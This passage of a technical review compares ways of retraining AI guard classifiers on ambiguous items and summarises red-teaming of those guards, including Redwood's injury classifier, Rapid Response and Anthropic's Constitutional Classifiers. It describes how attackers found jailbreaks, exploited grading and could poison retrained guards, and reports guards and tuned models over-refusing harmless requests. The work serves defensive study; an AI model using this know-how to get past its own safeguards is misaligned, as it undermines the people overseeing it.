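Reinforcement learning on the difficult items made the guard worse. The team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to an item, rewards those with correct labels, and makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Items with mixed verdicts should suit this method, since it has nothing to compare when the sampled answers are identical. In the best of many attempts with different settings, F1 rose by one point on one set of responses but fell by one to two points on every other task, for an overall loss of 1.1 points. Models trained this way also tended to miss more harmful items. How a developer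 uses ambiguous items therefore seems to matter at least as much as finding them.

### Separating failures from unstable cases

In DT-Guard, which Ant Group researchers published in July 2026, items that the guard always gets wrong receive different training from those it gets wrong only sometimes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, argue that preference training can't repair a consistent failure, because the model has produced no correct answer to prefer. The three methods treat the sampled items as follows:

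| Sampled answers | GuardReasoner | NVIDIA | DT-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Skips the item | Adds no extra copies | Skips the item |
| Mixed | Trains on a preference pair | Adds copies if two or three of four are correct | Trains on preference pairs |
| All wrong | Skips the item | Adds no extra copies | Trains on the correct answer, with reasoning |

DT-Guard samples three answers per item. Training on consistent failures is risky when labels are noisy, so the team first had another language model, GLM-5.1, relabel the data. If its label differed from the original, it labelled the item three more times. If those three labels agreed, experts checked the new label; otherwise, the item received a third label, "borderline". About 5.5% of the final 811,897 examples have this label. It reflects GLM-5.1's uncertainty about the content, so these examples need not be the ones that are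 difficult for DT-Guard.

The finished guard has 4 billion parameters and writes no reasoning in use. Instead it names the user's intent, the type of risk and the safety verdict. Its average F1 at successive stages was:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without intent labels or reasoning | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| With intent labels and selected reasoning | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
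| After training on consistent failures | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| After preference training on unstable cases | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

The last step added 1.4 points overall, the largest gain from mixed-verdict training in these studies, but the gain is less impressive when broken down by test set. The average on prompts rose by 2.7 points between the second row and the last, and more than nine-tenths of that rise came from two of the ten prompt sets, S-Eval and Sorry-Bench. The model in the second row had scored much lower on both sets than the model in the first (0.842 against 0.907 on S-Eval, and 0.702 against 0.816 on Sorry-Bench), and roughly three-quarters of the later improvement on these sets only made up for this loss.

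Training on consistent failures also had uneven effects. The guard's F1 score on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.867, then rose to 0.929 after preference training. The guard may have blocked more of the test's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts after the first step and fewer after the second, but the scores can't confirm this because F1 combines over-blocking and missed harm. Liu, Miao and colleagues don't report repeated runs or a version trained on random items.

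### How much the reasoning contributes

Sampling several answers is useful only if the reasoning can change the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, June 2026) tested this on GuardReasoner's training data. Resampling the reasoning and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to estimate the guard's likely verdict from its internal state during the reasoning. The estimated confidence that an item was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. The verdict therefore seems usually to be set before the guard generates its reasoning.

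An item with three answers against one counts as mixed, but its majority may stay the same, so the 5% figure isn't the share of items with mixed verdicts. The figure is consistent with the other studies, in which at most 15% to 18% of the training items were ambiguous. If 12% of items get mixed verdicts and two-thirds of the guard's answers on them are correct, classifying all of them correctly would still raise accuracy by four points. The gains in F1 were mostly below one point, so the retraining probably resolved only a small part of the doubtful cases in new data.

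Na then trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning, using one pass through the same data each time. Averaged over three runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. GuardReasoner's developers had reported 74.71 for their version without reasoning, so a weak baseline probably explains much of the benefit they found. Na also trained a version with reasoning but without the preference stage. It scored 81.93, against 82.05 for the released GuardReasoner of the same size. Na's scores varied by up to 0.4 points between runs, so this comparison gives no clear sign that the preference stage's training on ambiguous items helped.

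The controlled comparison covers only a small Llama model and an even smaller T5 model, on standard tests. Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning raised their larger model's F1 from 0.832 to 0.841 on standard tests, and from 0.845 to 0.878 when the guard had to apply a custom policy. Reasoning may therefore be more useful when the rule changes than when the guard has learned one fixed rule in training.

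Na's guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters, reads the text once and generates no text. Its average F1 was 82.90, and it used about a hundredth of the computation of the reasoning guard. When Na set each guard's threshold to block 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster so closely near 0 and 1 that they rank difficult items poorly. For a guard like LeanGuard, selecting examples within an ordinary band of scores might find near-threshold examples with less computation than repeated sampling, but Na did not try retraining on such a band.

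### Hard examples against random ones

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, included part of the control that the guard studies lack, but they trained models that answer users instead of guard models. They gave two Llama models 5,000 harmful prompts disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. Each model answered every prompt 64 times, and three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the prompts with mixed results, about 2,400 per model, and used one of the model's own harmless answers to each as the training target.

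They then trained one version on the half of the prompts that had most often produced harmful answers, and another on a random half. Both versions also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. On separate test prompts, the results were:

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, untrained | 11.5% | 22.4% |
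| 8 billion, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| 8 billion, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 billion, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| 3 billion, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Choosing the hardest prompts prevented more attacks, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. On the larger model, successful attacks fell by 2.8 points, while refusals of harmless look-alikes rose by 19 points. Lowering a filter's threshold could have a similar effect, and the results don't show whether the hardest prompts gave a better trade-off than random ones. A guard study that reported both kinds of error might find the same pattern.

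All the prompts in this comparison had mixed results, so it tests the effect of choosing harder prompts among them, not whether mixed results are a good reason to choose a prompt. Choosing prompts with mixed results also becomes less selective when each prompt is sampled many times. In the larger model's pool, 39% of the easier half had produced a harmful answer only once in 64 attempts.

### Moving the answers away from the threshold

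Unlike the methods above, Boundary Guidance, first released in October 2025, trains the model whose answers the guard screens, not the guard itself. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model only to avoid being blocked can push its answers to just below the guard's threshold, where the guard makes the most mistakes. Boundary Guidance instead rewards answers that score far from the threshold on either side.

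The argument assumes that as the guard's score for an answer rises, the value of blocking it never falls and the value of letting it through never rises. It also assumes that the threshold is set where the two values are equal. Under these assumptions, the system does worst when an answer scores exactly at the threshold, and never gets worse as the score moves away from it in either direction.

In the experiments, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

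$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is another model's rating of the answer's usefulness and $t$ is the probability of "unsafe" from Llama Guard 2. An answer scoring 0.48 gets 0.02 from the second term, while answers scoring 0.02 and 0.98 both get 0.48. The guard would let the first of these two through and block the second, in each case with a wide margin.

Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. After training, more of the models' answers to jailbreak prompts had extreme scores. For the smallest model, the share scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would have received after the guard had screened each answer, counting a blocked answer as completely harmless and completely unhelpful. The average ratings were:

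| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in harmfulness | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

(Changes may differ from the columns because of rounding.) Harmfulness fell for all four models. The changes in helpfulness for the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were too small to distinguish from chance. Since GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, the improvement isn't just the result of models learning to score well with the guard. But the comparison is with models that had no further training, and Ball and Haupt report ambiguous results when they compared the full reward with the usefulness rating alone.

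Rewarding distance from the threshold also reduced harmfulness in all four models when the usefulness rating was left out. The three larger models stayed about as helpful as before, but the smallest ended up refusing almost everything. Another variant rewarded high "unsafe" scores on harmful prompts, to make bad answers easier to catch. It increased harmfulness in three of the four models, because they wrote more openly harmful answers and the guard still missed some.

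The method also relies on the guard being right when it is confident. A harmful answer that scores 0.02 gets the same boundary reward as a harmless answer with the same score, so training can favour the answers the guard misjudges most. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk. They also leave open what happens when a model trained with one guard is used with another.

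## Guard models and adaptive attackers, 2022 to 2026

Developers retrained guards on ambiguous items and then tested them with prompts collected in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the new versions. A few teams have let people attack a text classifier after retraining it, but none of them chose training examples for their closeness to the threshold. In the study with the cleanest comparison, retraining doubled the time people needed to find a failure.

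### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In the 2022 study *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, people edited violent fiction until a classifier scored it below 5%. The classifier screened the output of a program that continues stories. It read three sentences and a proposed fourth, and blocked the fourth if that sentence introduced an injury to a character. Redwood chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

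The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 passages, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased those attacks, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier let through. In the third, contractors had an editing tool that helped them find weak points. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training passages. Each time, the team removed the same number of ordinary passages, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of passages.

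People labelled every example. Only 21% of the paraphrases in the training set still described an injury, so copying the original labels would have mislabelled most of them.

Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. The team assigned each person a classifier at random each day without revealing which one it was, and other contractors checked that the passages really described injuries. A smaller experiment compared the first and last classifiers with and without the tool. The average time to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals, was:

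| Attackers | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without it | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

These attackers could see the current classifier's score and revise their passages as they worked, so the result is much stronger evidence than a score on old attacks. But they used the same tool that contractors had used to write the third round of training data. The team also noticed that contractors submitted more ambiguous passages against the tougher classifiers. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack passages and 0.4% of ordinary ones. Redwood's own researchers, using the same tool with different approaches, found more blatant failures than the contractors did, so a skilled attacker might do better than these averages suggest.

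The classifiers performed almost equally well on the ordinary test. Of its 100,033 passages, 2,447 described injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two of these. Both also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. A story generator can write another sentence when one is blocked, but a guard for a public chatbot can't block a quarter of its users' harmless questions.

### Failures far from the threshold

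The contractors' training attacks had to score below 0.05, so selecting only examples that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 at the time would have excluded all of them.

However, the team later set the final thresholds at about 0.2%. A passage that scored 3% on the first classifier counted as a successful attack during collection, although that classifier would have blocked it at its final threshold of 0.17%. By the final standard, the classifier may therefore have already been right about some of the attacks used for training. The study doesn't report how many, so its results can't be used to separate the value of training on errors from the value of training on correct decisions.

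Redwood also tried emphasizing scores near the threshold. The usual loss falls by the same amount when an injury's score rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, but with a threshold of 2%, only the first change affects the decision. Classifiers trained with loss functions that accounted for this behaved much like the ordinary ones. Repeating the attack passages three to five times also had almost no effect. The team collected no rigorous data on either idea, so this is only weak evidence that extra emphasis doesn't help.

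The two missed injuries in the ordinary test suggest a more basic problem with retraining on natural items, which is that ordinary text contained very few of the failures that attackers exploited, whether near the threshold or far from it. The first classifier missed fewer than one in a thousand injuries in ordinary text, yet a contractor with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes. Training on items inside a narrow band will fix a disguised item that scores far below the band only if the classifier generalises to the disguise.

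Redwood's last classifier still had many weaknesses after three rounds of deliberately searching for attacks and training on them. New attacks on it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of these weaknesses seem to have existed from the start. Training on near-threshold items from ordinary users would probably remove fewer weaknesses, though the study didn't test this.

### Retraining on a few observed attacks

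Another approach is to accept that some attacks will succeed and retrain quickly after each one, as Lowd and Meek proposed for spam filters. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with Llama Guard 2. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. A language model then tried up to 1,000 times per type to write similar attacks with other harmful requests. The researchers trained the guard on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same on the training data.

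Averaged over three guarded models, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, which the training examples didn't include, by 93.6%.

To control for the amount of training, Peng and colleagues also trained the guard on just the six observed attacks, repeated until the dataset was as large as the others. Attacks then succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets, compared with 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set of variants. The variety of the examples therefore mattered a great deal. However, Peng and colleagues selected neither set by score, so this comparison doesn't test whether examples near the threshold are more useful.

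Each modified attack belonged to a type that the guard had already seen, and Peng and colleagues chose the modifications themselves. They didn't test whether retraining on five types of attack would stop a sixth, and they didn't let an attacker revise attacks against the retrained guard. The 93.6% figure is therefore evidence only about modest changes to known attacks.

Another defence in the same study, a filter made of text patterns, cut the success of same-type attacks by a factor of more than 15 but did markedly worse on the modified ones. The retrained guard lost less of its effect, probably because it had learned something more general than particular wordings.

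The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts after retraining. However, the test prompts and the harmless training prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the guard to WildChat may explain part of this result. The generated attacks were also imperfect. One was a request for an emergency warning device made from household items, and training the guard to treat such requests as attacks could cause over-blocking. Attackers could also poison a guard that is retrained on what they send.

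### What a fixed attack set leaves out

Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be a guard's scores before and after retraining, and $t$ its threshold. A fixed attack set $A_0$ often consists of attacks that beat the old guard, so $s_0(a) < t$ for every attack $a$ in it. The test measures the share that still get through:

$$\frac{|\{a \in A_0 : s_1(a) < t\}|}{|A_0|}.$$

An adaptive attacker with a harmful request $x$ can choose from a much larger set $A(x)$ of ways to word it, and needs only one that works:

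$$\min_{a \in A(x)} s_1(a) < t.$$

Retraining can bring the first quantity down to zero while the second condition still holds for every request.

The test also favours any new guard over the old one. $A_0$ contains only attacks that the old guard missed, so the success rate starts at 100% and can only fall. A guard retrained on the *old* data with a different random seed would probably catch some of these attacks too, although it had seen no new examples. A test of retraining should therefore include such a guard as a control, and measure the benefit of the new examples as the improvement beyond it.

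A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

GAIRAT's reported lead on images disappeared when other researchers changed the attack. Redwood's results show a milder version of the same problem in text. Its last classifier resisted attacks written for the earlier ones, but contractors still beat it with new attacks in 26 minutes. The results on old attacks show that retraining fixed known failures, while the contractors' time measures how much work it takes to find another.

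### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the largest tests of guards against people who keep trying to get past them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers as the model writes them. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content about dangerous weapons. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. The team used language models to write examples of each category, translate and reword them, and generate attacks, and also added ordinary harmless text.

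As with HaloGuard's pairs, the examples came from the policy, not the classifier's scores. Sharma and colleagues advise developers who generate attacks automatically to check that the "benign" queries don't approach the classification boundary, because queries near it make the data noisy. This is nearly the opposite of boundary-focused retraining. They base the advice on practical experience and say they haven't tested all their recommendations in controlled experiments, but it fits the evidence that labels near the threshold are less reliable.

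For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, explained how the system worked, and told participants which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

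None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues think many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the grading, for example with long answers that earned points without being very useful.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for any public service. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that a novice would need reliable help with many steps to build such a weapon. Focusing on universal jailbreaks is sensible for weapons, but less so for harms that need only one answer.

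Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with more categories of harmless content. They first tested the new method on the subject the participants had attacked. On a sample of the participants' prompts, it let through fewer than the prototype, and it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They caution that the result on those prompts may not be representative, because the participants had not designed them to beat the new version.

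A version targeting chemical weapons refused over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These attacks, too, came from a prepared collection. The guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations than the unguarded one and cost 23.7% more to run.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model directly in a demonstration that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported would run from 3 to 10 February. The system withstood attacks for five days. Four of the 339 active participants eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The delay was meaningful but short for a system that had done so well on stored attacks.

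### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems under continued attack. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one approach answered more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
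|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate of vulnerabilities per query halved between the first two systems, apparently without any new kind of training example. The first system judged answers without seeing the prompts, and attackers had learned to exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the answer classifier with their standard prompt classifier, which read the prompt and answer together without special training for the new task. It was also larger than the old answer classifier, which may have helped. Some failures that look like a badly placed boundary may therefore come from missing information, which retraining on near-threshold examples can't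 supply.

The final system begins with a linear probe, a linear classifier like the old spam filters, but with the guarded model's internal activations as its features. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first stage dismissed most cases and left the ambiguous ones to slower stages. The system uses extra computation to classify ambiguous cases rather than to train on them later. However, a harmful exchange that the probe scores very low never reaches the larger classifier.

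Cunningham and colleagues used scores to set weights when they trained the probe, but they gave the most weight to high scores rather than to those near the threshold. They weighted each position in a text in proportion to $e^z$, where $z$ is the probe's log-odds that the text is harmful. A position that the probe scores at 95% counts about 20 times as much as one at 50%. This heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless text, and lets the probe give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful text. The weights reduced attack success on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges. Because they address a problem specific to screening text as it appears, the result doesn't show whether boundary weighting would help elsewhere.

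The counts of vulnerabilities are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the first and final systems were equally vulnerable, the final one would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. If the underlying rates were equal, the newer systems would do at least this well between 4% and 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that the vulnerabilities were discovered independently. The systems also guarded different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and gave attackers sample questions with grading guides, which probably made those systems easier to attack.

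The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. They compare it instead with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

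In the same tests, attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one for the second system after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report no separate result from outside experts for the final system, so the absence of a universal jailbreak there is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

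### Raising the attacker's cost

A defender can reasonably argue that a guard model doesn't have to be unbeatable. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer gave up when disguising a message took more effort than delivering it was worth, and some people attacking language models will do the same.

Account limits make each failed attempt more costly. Suppose an attempt gets through with probability $p$, and the provider closes an account after $m$ blocked attempts. The chance of success before the account closes is

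$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 1/1{,}000$ and $m = 20$, this is about 2%, so an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. If retraining halves $p$, the attacker needs about 100. Without the limit, halving $p$ would only mean sending 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000, which a program can do easily. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so attackers who apply what they learn from one account to the next would need fewer accounts. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the guard, as spammers did with SpamAssassin.

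Monitoring can limit how long a successful attack works. If an attack takes 30 hours to find and the provider blocks it a day after its first use, the attacker gets 24 hours of use for 30 hours of work. Retraining on variants of the attack, as Peng and colleagues did, may also block the next few attacks the attacker would try. But the provider first has to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise harmful answers after sending them. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm.

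Evasion can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested a Claude model on difficult science questions under two attacks that disguised both the questions and the answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Small losses of quality add up when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% with partial help. If a guard leaves attackers with full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest, the average success rate per step falls to 77%. The chance of completing a ten-step task then falls from 60% to 7%. Real attackers can notice mistakes and ask again, so the reduction would probably be smaller, but a guard that attackers sometimes beat could still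 prevent most of the harm.

This reply supports retraining in general. It supports retraining on near-threshold examples in particular only if they increase the effort an attack requires by more than the same number of other examples would.

### A fair trial

To find out, a developer could start with one guard and retrain four copies of it. Each copy would get the same number of new examples from a different source:

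| Copy | New examples |
|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary traffic, chosen at random |
| Near-threshold | Ordinary items that the guard classified correctly but narrowly |
| Misclassified | Ordinary items that the guard got wrong |
| Attacker-written | New attacks that got past the guard |

The near-threshold set should leave out examples the classifier got wrong, because the disputed question is whether the ones it narrowly got right are worth training on. The same people should label all four sets, with several labels per item, and each copy of the classifier should get the same number of training updates. A fifth copy, retrained only on the old data, would show how much retraining changes the results without new examples.

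The developer would then set each copy's threshold to block the same share of a fresh sample of harmless traffic. Otherwise a copy could look more robust only because it blocks more of everything, which may have happened when Gupta and colleagues trained models on the hardest prompts. Attackers would start from scratch on each copy without knowing which one they had, and independent labellers would check their successes. The developer would mainly measure the time and the number of attempts per success. To see whether any advantage lasts, the developer would retrain each copy on the same kind of examples as before and have it attacked again.

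The trial needs more failures to detect a smaller effect. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about 33 failures per copy when the time per failure doubles, and about 315 when it rises by 25%. At the speeds Redwood measured with its tool, finding 315 failures would take roughly 70 to 140 hours of attacks per copy, and somewhat more if attackers differ in skill. Anthropic's final system would be impractical to test because attackers found one high-risk vulnerability per 1,736 hours, so even 33 would take about 57,000 hours. Testing a weaker guard on a less dangerous topic would make the trial practical.

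Like the studies of ambiguous items, the work by Redwood, Anthropic, and Peng and colleagues doesn't include this comparison. Redwood came closest. It used training sets of equal size and collected new attacks on each classifier from attackers who didn't know which one they faced. It replaced ordinary passages with attacks, so in effect it compared the first and last rows of the table. The full comparison would also need a training set of narrowly correct decisions, another of ordinary errors, and thresholds matched for over-blocking.
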